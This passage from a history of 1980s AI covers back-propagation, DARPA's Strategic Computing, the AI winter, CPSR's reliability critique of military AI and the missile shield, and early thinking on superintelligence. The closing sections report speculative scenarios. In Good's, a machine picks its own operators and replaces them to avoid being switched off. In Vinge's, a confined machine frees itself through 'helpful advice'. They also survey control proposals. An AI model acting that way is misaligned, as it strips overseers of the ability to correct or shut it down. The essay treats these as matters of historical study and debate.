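One such method, the neural network, was available. The adjustable numbers on the connections between its units are called weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown that networks with one layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Adding layers removed the limit, but researchers needed an efficient way to adjust weights deep inside the network. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described one, called back-propagation, in *Nature*.

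A simplified chain with two weights shows how back-propagation works. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 0.8. The middle unit has the value 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The correct answer is 1, so the output is too low. Raising the first weight by 0.1 would add 0.08 to the output, while raising the second by 0.1 would add only 0.05, so both weights should go up, the first by more. Back-propagation works backward from the error and calculates these effects for every weight in one pass. The program then adjusts each weight slightly and repeats the process with many examples, without anyone having to state a rule.

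The main AI programmes paid little attention to machine learning. None of Strategic Computing's four areas of AI was devoted to learning as such. The federal figures in the National Research Council's study don't show how much AI funding went to learning, because they divide the money only by agency and by basic or applied research. Textbooks are a rough guide to its standing. Haigh found that the most widely used one, by Patrick Winston, never mentioned neural networks, and that Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. DARPA did commission a study of neural networks in 1987, but their revival took place mostly outside the leading AI laboratories.

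Results from the 1990s suggest that a different method alone would not have brought the governments' programmes to human-level performance. Bell Labs began training neural networks on handwritten ZIP codes in the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 the resulting technology was in commercial machines that read cheques. This was a success, but telling ten digits apart is much easier than interpreting a street. Japan's Real World Computing programme emphasised neural networks for about ten years and did not reach human-level performance either. Hinton's later explanation, which *ARPA and SCI* repeats, was that computers had been thousands of times too slow and collections of examples thousands of times too small, and that researchers had also got some details of the networks wrong.

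Data was scarce because most text was still on paper. IBM's speech researchers got their best collection, about 100 million words, from legal documents that the company had typed into computers while defending itself against antitrust cases.

### Did competition cause the failure?

Competition did harm some of the work. DARPA had promised Congress military applications, so the contractor for its self-driving vehicle, Martin Marietta, had to pass public demonstrations on fixed dates. Its engineers increasingly built whatever the next demonstration required. One obstacle-avoidance program was so specialised that it worked only on roads, and its developers could not test it in a car park. ICOT's commitment to special machines, described earlier, had a similar effect.

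DARPA also tested its contractors' speech programs every year. These tests spread the best techniques quickly among competing groups, but the National Research Council suggests that they may also have reduced the variety of approaches. It concludes that agencies should support competing methods, including unfashionable ones, because nobody could have predicted that statistics would work so well for speech recognition.

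Roland and Shiman argue that Strategic Computing failed largely because its managers succeeded with some components but never connected them into a system. Management was unsettled, with seven people running DARPA between 1983 and 1993, one of them as acting director. But *ARPA and SCI* argues that better management would not have helped, because the expert systems had no use for the programme's fast parallel computers when they arrived.

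Competition was probably not the main cause, because groups working under different conditions also failed. Lenat had decades and no military deadlines. Brooks rejected the standard methods, and Hinton left the American military funding system. None of them had a machine with general abilities by 2000. If competition had been the main cause, at least one of these groups should have got much further than the national programmes did.

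Almost certainly, no organisation could have reached human-level performance across most tasks by the 1990s. A less hurried effort might have avoided some waste and brought learning methods forward by a few years, though it is hard to say how many. The shortage of computing power alone would have prevented a gain of several decades.

### The AI winter

Some researchers saw trouble coming while funding was still plentiful. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel on whether expectations had risen too high, held at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale (not John McDermott, who wrote XCON and was also on the panel) described a worst case in which, five years later, Strategic Computing's vehicles would have failed, the Fifth Generation would have gone nowhere, the start-up companies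 would have collapsed, and researchers would be renaming their projects to hide any link with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter, but he did not think it very likely.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, expected large companies to cause the trouble. They were setting up AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. He expected company presidents to complain to senior Pentagon officials when these groups disappointed them. He included himself among those who had promised too much. Ten years earlier, when a colleague told him that his goals were too hard, he had answered that he could reach them in ten years, but he had not reached them.

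Marvin Minsky was not on the panel, and the transcript mentions him only as a guest at a different event that week. *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, gives the usual account, which credits the warning to both him and Schank. Minsky may have said something similar elsewhere.

Other panellists were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA forecast a shake-out among companies but expected government money to continue. John McDermott thought disappointed customers would become better informed rather than turn against the field. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State expected an "AI dusk" and criticised the belief that the problem could be solved by running 30,000 rules on faster machines, an approach close to what DARPA was planning.

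Much of the worst case came true. DARPA gave up its vehicle project at the end of 1987, and most of the start-ups failed. By the 1990s companies were selling rule-based programs as "business logic". But the Japanese government did not abandon computing, and its spending on ICOT peaked in 1991. Complaints from Schank's company presidents also don't seem to have been decisive at DARPA. Jack Schwartz, who took over its main computing office in 1987, already believed that AI had no unifying principles and that expert systems were just clever programming for special cases. He let DARPA's contracts for general-purpose expert system tools run out and did not renew them.

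Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. DARPA's information sciences budget, which paid for its basic AI research, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* points out that a market bust damages research as well as sales. Students and junior researchers suffered most from the shortage of grants. But useful programs continued to spread under other names. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though changes in patent rules account for some of the increase.

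Popular histories describe two AI winters, one in the 1970s and one after 1987. Haigh argues that the first never happened, because the AI research community grew steadily throughout the 1970s. According to the podcast network TWiT's summary of an interview with him, the cuts hurt a few elite laboratories, whose members later described their own experience as the whole field's. This fits the uneven American cuts described earlier better than it fits Britain, where the Lighthill report damaged confidence for years. A general winter in the 1970s looks doubtful, but there were local ones.

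Haigh accepts that there was a second AI winter and says it lasted two decades, but he has found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses. In South Korea, publications and funding rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh thinks research became more varied once people lost faith in the dominant methods. The winter delayed some work, but most of the programmes of the 1980s were in difficulty before it began, so it cannot explain why they missed their goals.

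### What became of the promises

Programs can now do most of what the planners of the early 1980s described, mostly by learning from examples. Conversation took the longest. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program and then say which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. The test measures imitation, not every ability that good conversation requires.

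The dates below depend on what counts as credible. For driving, the table uses the date Waymo opened the first public taxi service with nobody at the wheel, near Phoenix. An earlier date would be reasonable if motorway driving with a driver ready to take over counts.

| Ability | First credibly achieved | Method | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997, Deep Blue | Search with a hand-built evaluation of positions | Programs on ordinary phones beat any human player; the best now use neural networks to evaluate positions |
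| Dictation | 1997, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, with 23,000 words | Statistics of sounds and word sequences | A standard feature of phones and computers, using neural networks; noise and unfamiliar accents still cause errors |
| Translation | About 2016 for readable text in major languages | Neural networks trained on translated sentences | Free and instant for many languages; weaker where little text exists, and people still check important documents |
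| Road driving | 2020, Waymo | Learned perception, laser and radar sensors, detailed maps | Driverless taxis operate in parts of some cities, but not everywhere a person can drive |
| Conversation | 2022, ChatGPT | A large neural network trained on text and on people's ratings of its answers | Fluent on almost any subject, in speech or writing, but sometimes confidently wrong |
| Expert advice | 1979 for MYCIN's narrow task; about 2023 across many fields | Handwritten rules; later, neural networks trained on text | Broad and often very good, but harder to check than an expert system, whose explicit steps *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* counts as an advantage |

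## Who warned that military AI could not be trusted, and were they heard?

A brittle program in a missile-warning system could help to start a war. In October 1981 Severo Ornstein, a computer engineer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and several colleagues set up an internal mailing list for people worried about nuclear war. Researchers from Stanford and from other companies joined the discussion, and in the summer of 1982 the group took the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). It led the public criticism of Strategic Computing and of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a far more expensive programme that many people confused with Strategic Computing.

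### How CPSR began

Ornstein knew military computing first-hand. He had started his career on SAGE, the computerised American air-defence system, and then helped to build the ARPANET with Robert Kahn, who later conceived Strategic Computing. PARC was a good place for dissenters. In *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, a history of CPSR based on archives and interviews, Finn and DuPont (2020) write that researchers knew PARC as a place to work on computing without pressure to apply for DARPA money. Its managers neither supported the activists nor threatened them. Elsewhere, some members lost opportunities because of the military's influence over research funding, and a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth.

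The founders modelled CPSR on Physicians for Social Responsibility, which had shown how a profession could use its expertise to oppose nuclear war. They registered CPSR as a non-profit in early 1983 and limited it mainly to education. Local chapters chose their own projects. Lucy Suchman, a researcher at PARC, led discussions about whether members should call computerised weapons wrong or say only that they would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the group's first president, favoured technical arguments.

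The choice to focus on reliability let people with different politics work together, and it gave CPSR an authority that other peace groups lacked. But someone who objects to a weapon only because it is unreliable has no objection left if engineers make it reliable.

### The case against Strategic Computing

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published their critique of Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. Its central argument runs roughly as follows:

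1. AI systems, like all computer systems, may act wrongly in situations that their builders did not anticipate.
2. Testers can try only the situations they think of and can reproduce, and nobody can rehearse a nuclear war. Testing therefore cannot remove the danger.
3. Nobody should let a system with this weakness make decisions where an error would be devastating.
4. AI systems should therefore not make such decisions.

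Experience with expert systems strongly supported the claim about unanticipated situations. The step from that claim to the conclusion is less secure, because people also make bad decisions when surprised, especially if they are tired or rushed. Critics of automatic weapons needed to show that people handle surprises better than programs do. They had good evidence from false alarms where officers had time to think, but much less for cases where an officer has only seconds or gets all his information from the same computer.

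The 1984 argument is also narrower than some of the group's language. According to Roland and Shiman, CPSR members said that Strategic Computing would produce "killer robots" and asked how a robot tank would recognise friendly troops or children in its path. The argument does not count against a program that schedules ship repairs, and it does not clearly cover one that only advises. But an officer with three minutes to act on a program's advice can hardly check it, so keeping a person formally in charge may not make much difference.

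Ornstein, Smith and Suchman repeated their case in *Communications of the ACM* in February 1985. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, replied in the next issue, and the journal printed rejoinders from Ornstein and two other critics in August. Both sides agreed that AI was central to the programme, though it was the part CPSR trusted least. Cooper had told Congress that the armed forces had little use for ordinary supercomputers, which did scientific arithmetic, and needed machines that could reason with symbols.

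### Why a correct program can still be wrong

Some computer scientists hoped that mathematical proofs could cover cases that testers would never try. A programmer first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Somebody then proves that the program meets the specification for every possible input.

Smith argued in a 1985 paper that proving a program "correct" establishes less than the word suggests. People write a specification with a model in mind, a simplified description of the part of the world the program will deal with. A proof can show that the program fits the specification, but not that the model fits the world, because the world is not a mathematical object.

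His example was a false alarm of 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland detected the Moon rising and reported it as a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who conferred about the report doubted it because the radar had only recently gone into service, there was no particular crisis, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

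The mistake probably arose because a radar measures distance by timing the gap between a pulse and its echo. Suppose, to use round figures, that a radar sends a pulse every 0.04 seconds. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.57 seconds to come back, and by then the radar has sent 64 more pulses. The echo arrives 0.01 seconds after the latest of them. If the computer matches the echo to that pulse, it calculates a distance of 1,500 kilometres instead of about 385,000.

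A specification might have required the computer to match each echo with the latest pulse and report any large object approaching within range. A correct program, one that met this specification perfectly, would still have reported the Moon, because the underlying model wrongly assumed that nothing beyond the radar's normal range could send back a detectable echo. Engineers could add the Moon to the model afterwards, but only because they had seen the problem. The officers did better because they considered where Khrushchev was that day, a fact no designer had thought to include.

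Smith's argument doesn't show that every computer system is too dangerous to use. Aircraft designers rely on models too, and aircraft are fairly safe. But those designers can correct their models using what they learn from thousands of flights and the occasional crash. The builders of a system meant for a single nuclear war would have no such chance to correct theirs.

### The missile shield

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", in March 1983, about two weeks after CPSR was incorporated. Sensors would detect Soviet nuclear missile launches, computers would track the missiles and assign weapons to them, and several layers of weapons would fire at them in flight. Finn and DuPont put the cost at $22 billion over eight years, while Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion over ten. Estimates for a complete shield ran from $400 billion to $800 billion.

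Strategic Computing and the Strategic Defense Initiative were easy to confuse because they began in the same year, had similar names and both depended on advanced computing. Part of the missile-defence research had started inside DARPA, and Cooper had named the Strategic Defense Initiative. Many critics suspected that Strategic Computing was a way of hiding some of the cost of missile defence.

Roland and Shiman found no evidence for this. Cooper and his superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, did not believe the shield could work and feared that it would take money from better projects. The White House gave the shield a separate office so that doubters in the Defense Department could not suppress it. The office began with $1.6 billion of existing research, collected from DARPA and other agencies, and $400 million of new money. Cooper later said that he had "dumped" as many missile-defence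 technologies on the office as he could.

The missile-defence programme did later pay for some of Strategic Computing's research, but the suspicion that Strategic Computing began as a front for the shield was wrong. After budget cuts in the mid-1980s, Stephen Squires, who ran DARPA's work on parallel computers, offered the missile-defence office technical help in return for funds. The office contributed $15.2 million in 1987 and a total of $209.2 million by 1992, which paid for software and several experimental computers.

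### Parnas resigns

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, did more than any other critic to damage the shield's credibility. He was an authority on designing large programs and had long advised the US Navy. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the missile-defence office on computing. He wrote that its stated goals "cannot be attained", and that at the first meetings he could see "the dollar figures dazzling everyone". He added that some of the speakers were delighted to have an unattainable goal because it offered unlimited technical challenges.

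He explained his reasons in a series of short papers, which CPSR sold to the public. He argued that engineers cannot test software as they test a bridge. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will also hold 15, because small changes in load cause small changes in strain. But a program can work for inputs of 10 and 20 and fail completely for 15. To be sure it works, testers would have to try every combination of conditions, and a large program has too many to try.

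Large programs can nevertheless become dependable, because people use them, find the faults and repair them. Parnas argued that this could not happen with the shield:

- Nobody could know in advance exactly what the attacking missiles and decoys would look like to the sensors.
- The enemy would try to destroy or deceive parts of the system while it was running.
- There could be no realistic test short of a nuclear attack.
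- The battle would be over in less than an hour, so programmers could not correct mistakes during it.

He did not think AI would help. Nobody could supply the rules for an expert system, because no one had ever fought off thousands of missiles. He also doubted that mathematical proof or programs that write other programs would solve the problem, since both require a specification and nobody knew enough to write a good one.

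### What the shield's defenders answered

Some of the replies were serious. William Perry, a future secretary of defense, and Duane Adams, a future deputy director of DARPA, had already disputed the claim that no one could write adequate software for missile defence. Their analysis was an appendix to a December 1984 Defense Science Board report.

The panel that Parnas had left gave a more detailed answer at the end of 1985. It agreed that a single, tightly coordinated system would be extremely hard to program, but thought a shield could be built from many loosely connected groups of weapons, each fighting largely on its own. Engineers could test one group more thoroughly than the whole, and a fault in one wouldn't necessarily stop the rest. This was an improvement, but if every group ran the same program, they would all share its mistakes, and a decoy that fooled one would fool the others.

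Other defenders pointed to the American telephone network, which ran on an enormous amount of software and rarely failed. But engineers had spent years repairing the network while it carried calls every day, so it is a better example of how software becomes reliable than of software that works the first time.

Defenders also said the shield did not need to be perfect, because Soviet generals could not be confident of a successful first strike if it might stop most of their missiles. Parnas's argument is weaker against this modest goal than against Reagan's hope of making nuclear weapons obsolete. He answered that the United States could never trust an untested shield enough to give up its own missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to assume that it might work and build more missiles. This was a political forecast, and his expertise in software gave it no special authority.

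The dispute reached a wide audience. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky recalls writing about the shield's software for *The Atlantic* in June 1985. He believes his was the first popular article to explain the problem. That autumn he attended a debate at MIT between four prominent computer scientists, which *The New York Times* and other national papers covered. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with the sceptics, seeing a significant risk that a missile defence would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

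### Computers and accidental war

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and a CPSR member, discussed a series of false alarms in the systems already in use in his 1987 study of computer reliability and nuclear war. In November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into the live warning system. In June 1980, displays at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed missiles coming from submarines, and bomber crews started their engines.

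A faulty chip had caused the alarm of June 1980. The warning centre regularly sent test messages reporting zero attacking missiles, and the chip sometimes changed a 0 to a 2. The equipment did not check the messages well enough to catch the change. Officers concluded that the alarm was false because the number on the screens kept changing in a way that made no sense, and the radars and satellites showed no attack.

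People disagreed about what such cases proved. Defence officials could say that the safeguards had worked every time. Borning worried more about how much depended on people having time to compare sources of information. He thought no one could show that the computers were reliable enough for a policy of "launch on warning", in which a country fires its missiles before the enemy's arrive. He also pointed out that the American and Soviet systems monitored each other, so if a false alarm led one side to prepare its forces, the other might detect this and do the same.

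This argument is stronger than a count of computer faults, because each side could follow its rules sensibly and still increase the danger. It also applies to very simple equipment, and neither the chip nor the simulated attack involved AI.

In the late 1980s, DARPA's Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment examined whether AI programs could help revise nuclear targets quickly, for instance after the Soviet Union moved its mobile missile launchers. Little about the experiment is public, and it is unclear how well the software worked or whether the Strategic Air Command ever relied on it. The software seems to have been meant to prepare plans, not to launch weapons. Even so, commanders would have been under great pressure to accept a plan they had no time to check.

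### What DARPA told Congress

Cooper and other officials appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 25 April 1984. The shield was supposed to hit Soviet missiles in the few minutes while their engines were still burning, and Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked whether anyone could notify the president in time for him to make an informed decision.

Cooper called the question hypothetical and Tsongas's argument spurious, and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him he did not want the programme in the hands of "a man like you", and CPSR members decided they did not want Cooper in charge of Strategic Computing either.

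The exchange is odd in retrospect, because Cooper also distrusted the shield. Roland and Shiman think he was trying to be a good soldier. He was right that nobody had yet designed the system, but any design that had to fire within a few minutes of a launch would leave the president almost no time, so somebody would have to authorise a computer or a junior officer in advance.

### Other views among computer scientists

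Most of the field did not share CPSR's objections to Strategic Computing, partly because few researchers had a financial reason to oppose it. The programme added new funds to DARPA's computing budget without taking any from existing projects. Supporters thought it could change computer science research for generations. Finn and DuPont cite a 1985 assessment by Mark Stefik, who also worked at PARC, as an example of this view. CPSR feared such a change because it expected military needs to decide the direction of research.

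John McCarthy saw professional responsibility differently. In an unfinished note that used the group's name as its title, *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (McCarthy, 1984), he proposed an organisation to find and promote ways computers could improve society. He complained that public bodies and universities mostly used computers to do their old work more cheaply. One of his suggestions was a database with enough physical detail about doctors and lawyers to expose people with bogus qualifications.

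McCarthy was right that failing to build something useful can also do harm, a point CPSR tended to neglect. But his note doesn't mention weapons, so it is not an answer to the 1984 critique. A person could agree with the whole note and still want to keep computers away from decisions about nuclear war.

Some of the doubters were people the Pentagon could not easily dismiss. Frederick Brooks had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett had helped to create SAGE. Both served on the Defense Science Board group that reviewed military uses of the new computing in 1984. Everett thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed faster computers. Brooks feared that the plan would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved.

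Brooks and Everett shared CPSR's doubts about AI, but they worried about waste and poor results, while CPSR worried about catastrophe. Roland and Shiman note that Brooks and Everett's objections were buried in a generally favourable report on a programme that had already started.

### Did the warnings change anything?

Roland and Shiman's book does not support the story that CPSR persuaded DARPA to abandon an automated nuclear defence system, although people have cited it as a source. In that story, CPSR argued that such a large program was bound to contain bugs and would amount to a "doomsday machine". Roland and Shiman describe the doomsday argument as one that critics made about the missile shield, and nowhere say that it convinced DARPA. The agency's missile-defence research continued after moving to the new office, and Cooper and DeLauer had developed their own doubts about the shield.

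CPSR's opposition may even have helped Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman write that it raised the programme's credibility in the Pentagon, because generals liked the idea of the robot weapons the critics condemned. The claim is plausible, but it rests on one interview, given about ten years later by Lynn Conway, who helped to write and run the programme.

The critique in the *Bulletin* also came late, appearing in 1984, after Congress had approved Strategic Computing in December 1983. In the summer of 1986 DARPA hired seven teams of contractors to work on "smart weapons", including an unmanned aircraft that would fly deep into enemy territory, find a target and bomb it. CPSR had predicted that research on self-driving vehicles would lead to a weapon like this. Technical limits, rather than ethical concerns at DARPA, kept Strategic Computing from producing the autonomous weapons that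 the group feared.

The critics probably had more influence on the missile shield. They made software a central part of the public argument, and Congress's advisers took the problem seriously. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, but it is hard to say how much the critics contributed to that outcome, since the weapons were also far from ready, the cost was enormous and the Cold War ended.

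### The turn to civil liberties

CPSR had its clearest successes on other subjects. In 1988 it reported on the FBI's plans for the National Crime Information Center, a national database of criminal records. The group objected on privacy grounds and repeated its familiar argument about reliability, warning that the system might wrongly flag innocent people. The FBI kept the database but then dropped a proposed feature that would have let it track people's movements even if they had not been charged with a crime. Eric Roberts, a later president of CPSR, said the group had received public credit for the decision. CPSR also lobbied successfully for a rule that SEMATECH, a chip-making consortium partly funded by the Pentagon, had to consult environmental groups and labour unions.

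Civil liberties had entered the group's work almost by accident. Gary Chapman, its executive director, recalled that in the mid-1980s he and Ornstein were looking for more varied newsletter articles and kept receiving good ones on the subject. Civil liberties became much more important to the group after 1989, when the threat of nuclear war seemed to be fading. Membership had peaked at 3,100, in 21 chapters, in 1988–89, then fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995. Foundation grants had also dried up, and for a time CPSR risked being unable to pay its staff.

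The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new and well-funded group that campaigned for freedom online, rescued CPSR in 1990 with $275,000 for work on civil liberties. It was the largest donation in CPSR's history. Several founders were uneasy. Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU and was a former president of CPSR, observed that lawyers were doing most of this work and that his knowledge of computers had little to do with it. Ornstein agreed. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the programme on reliability and risk because the armed forces were still putting computers into critical systems.

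They did not get their way. CPSR's Washington office lobbied officials on privacy, and in 1994 the office's director, Marc Rotenberg, became head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a new organisation that CPSR had helped to found. CPSR continued with a shrinking membership until 2013.

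## Who worried then about machines more intelligent than people?

A few people feared machines more intelligent than people, whereas CPSR feared that armed forces would trust programs that weren't intelligent enough for the job. The best-known form of the first fear comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design an even better one, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind.

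Good was hopeful at the time. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine soon, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already considered international rivalry. He wanted a single machine under the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit by satellite and join together.

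By 1970 Good was warier. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes him explaining why people could not simply switch the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who did not fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good proposed an association to study the problem and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

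### Fredkin's approach to Moscow

Edward Fredkin was closer to the main American laboratories. According to the Computer History Museum's *Edward Fredkin*, he left college at 19 to become an Air Force pilot and came to computing in 1956, when the Air Force sent him to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. He later ran Project MAC, the MIT laboratory that DARPA had funded generously.

In interviews that Pamela McCorduck published in 1979, four years before her book with Feigenbaum, Fredkin said it would be very hard to keep a machine a million times smarter than its owner as a slave. He also thought a ban was hopeless, because a five-dollar computer was already better than one that had cost five million dollars twenty years earlier, so one day somebody could develop AI in private. He said the Russians were working hard on it too, and he didn't think this made them evil. He thought the only reasonable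 course was to do the work in a way that promised to be best for everyone.

He seems to have acted on this. He apparently wrote a letter in the early or mid-1980s inviting a researcher to an East–West meeting in Bratislava, where the Soviet bloc had opened an AI laboratory in 1982. The writer was about to return to Moscow for more talks. The agenda included technical papers and a discussion of an international centre. The writer wanted each side to be ready to respond immediately to a positive step by the other.

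The plan for a shared centre was meant to encourage cooperation more than to impose control. The centre might have made both sides less afraid of falling behind, but it could not have stopped a laboratory that stayed outside, and Fredkin himself doubted that anything could. The national programmes included nothing like it.

Fredkin was partly gloomy about clever machines, but Kurzweil (2001), in *Turing's Prophecy*, also quotes him comparing them to cranes and mechanical diggers, which had outdone people at physical work without making him feel any worse about being human.

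### Drexler and Moravec

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was mainly about nanotechnology, building things atom by atom, but it also dealt with advanced AI. Drexler thought a power that led in either technology might overwhelm its rivals. If the democracies alone held back, somebody else would take the lead, so he wanted them to stay ahead while developing defences and seeking agreements.

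Feigenbaum and McCorduck had also warned about falling behind, but they saw danger only in losing. Drexler thought the winner could be in danger too. A country that hurries is less likely to come second, but it has less time to make its own machines safe. Drexler hoped to manage the danger from a country's own machines by confining them, physically or with rules, so that people could examine their results before using them.

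Hans Moravec went further and welcomed the prospect of machines succeeding people. In *Mind Children* he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would eventually seek their own fortunes while their human parents faded away. He accepted that they threatened human existence, and that even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in competition. But in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he argued that our culture had very little choice but to rush towards them, because a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding Sun would sooner or later destroy a culture that stopped growing.

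Moravec's argument is a poor reason to rush. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives roughly once in 100 million years, so waiting another century would add about a one-in-a-million chance of an impact. The Sun will last for billions of years. A new virus is a more urgent danger, but people may be able to prepare for one without building a successor to humanity. The argument also depends on counting the machines' survival as the survival of "our culture", which a reader who cares about people need not accept.

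### Vinge's argument about competition

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, made the most direct connection between this danger and rivalry. He wrote his essay for a symposium in March 1993 that a NASA research centre had co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He thought that competition made this unavoidable if it was technically possible:

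1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. A law or custom against an advance does not bind everyone who could make it.
3. A ban therefore lets somebody else get the advance, and the advantage, first.
4. Governments can see this, so work will continue even if all of them are terrified of the result.
5. If superhuman intelligence is possible, somebody will build it.

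Vinge applied the same reasoning to safeguards. He thought rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so people would choose more dangerous ones. Researchers later used formal models of technology races to study the trade-off between speed and safety.

The first step in Vinge's argument requires a real competitive advantage, but the evidence from the 1980s shows only that people believed in one. British ministers approved the Alvey Programme without reliable figures for Japanese spending, because they were sure that a rival's success would hurt them. Neither ICOT nor Symbolics gained a lasting advantage, though XCON did save DEC money.

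The steps about bans have not been tested, because no government tried to forbid research on machine intelligence. Evidence from other technologies is mixed. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built a large programme, which supports Vinge's claim that a ban may not bind everyone. But the Soviet programme brought no obvious advantage, and the American decision held, so a country can sometimes give up a weapon even when a rival cheats.

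His claim about safeguards is also weaker than it looks, because although some restrictions reduce what a machine can do, customers may pay more for a machine they can trust. DEC, for example, would not have wanted a version of XCON that configured orders faster but made more mistakes.

Vinge's case against confinement is stronger. If a machine thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have the equivalent of nearly two years to plan its next message while a guard spent one minute reading the last. Over time, Vinge argued, it could offer "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Speed would not help a machine with nothing useful to say, but people would have little reason to build and confine one.

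Vinge admitted that he might be wrong about the technology. At an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of parallel computers, most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought single neurons might be so powerful that computers were still ten billion times too weak. Vinge also looked for a safer route in technology that improved human abilities, but he conceded that some of those proposals were frightening too.

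Good eventually reached much the same conclusion about rivalry. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes an autobiographical note that Good wrote in 1998 for an award ceremony, though nobody read it aloud there. Good now suspected that he should replace "survival" with "extinction" in his earlier sentence about human survival, because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

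### A first law for software

Some researchers were looking for ways to control machines. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (Turney, 1991), published in the newsletter of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, reviewed about ten. Peter Turney, who worked at a Canadian government laboratory, found a problem with almost all of them. For instance, only another super-intelligent machine could supervise a super-intelligent machine, and he compared this to trusting wolves to keep each other from attacking sheep. He concluded that it was time to think about the problem, twenty-one years after Good had called for an association to do so.

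Turney also discussed the laws that Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Turney pointed out that a machine following it would have to decide who counted as human. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) considered what the laws implied for information technology. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington then tried to turn part of the first law into a working method.

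*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) begins with two accidents caused by machines that obeyed their orders. A robot fills a pothole but leaves an oil slick and a steamroller on a busy road. A program, asked to free some disk space, deletes irreplaceable files.

Their solution used two kinds of constraint. It was for a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. W<sub>0</sub> is the state of the world at the start, and W<sub>1</sub> to W<sub>n</sub> are the states after each of the planner's n actions.

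- **dont-disturb(C)**: anything of kind C that is true in W<sub>0</sub> must still be true in every state from W<sub>1</sub> to W<sub>n</sub>. This overrides human orders.
- **restore(C)**: anything of kind C that is true in W<sub>0</sub> must be true again in W<sub>n</sub>, unless the order itself requires otherwise.

The first constraint is for safety and the second is for tidiness, such as closing a drawer after using it. Neither requires the program to repair damage that was there before it started. A program that does nothing therefore obeys every safety constraint, so these constraints can never contradict one another.

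Suppose the safety constraint requires every document either to remain on the disk or to have a copy on tape. The planner is trying to free space and considers deleting a document called paper.tex. It checks the effects of deletion against the constraint and finds a violation unless there is a copy on tape. It then has four possible responses:

1. Disavow the problem, if the harmful effect was already true at the start. Here it was not, because the document still exists.
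2. Confront it, if the action causes harm only in certain conditions, by preventing those conditions. Moving a table breaks a vase only if the vase is standing on it, so a robot could take the vase off first. Deleting a file always removes it, so this does not help here.
3. Evade it with an extra action that keeps the constraint true. The planner can copy paper.tex to tape and then delete it.
4. Refuse to use the action and look for another way to free the space. If there is none, refuse the order.

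The check is quick, though refusing actions can force the planner into a much longer search. Knowing what to protect is harder, because somebody has to write a constraint about oil on roads before the robot will avoid leaving any, much as somebody had to write every rule in an expert system. According to *History of AI Risk Thought*, Marvin Minsky had worried in 1984 about a broader form of this problem, that people may find it hard to express what they really want.

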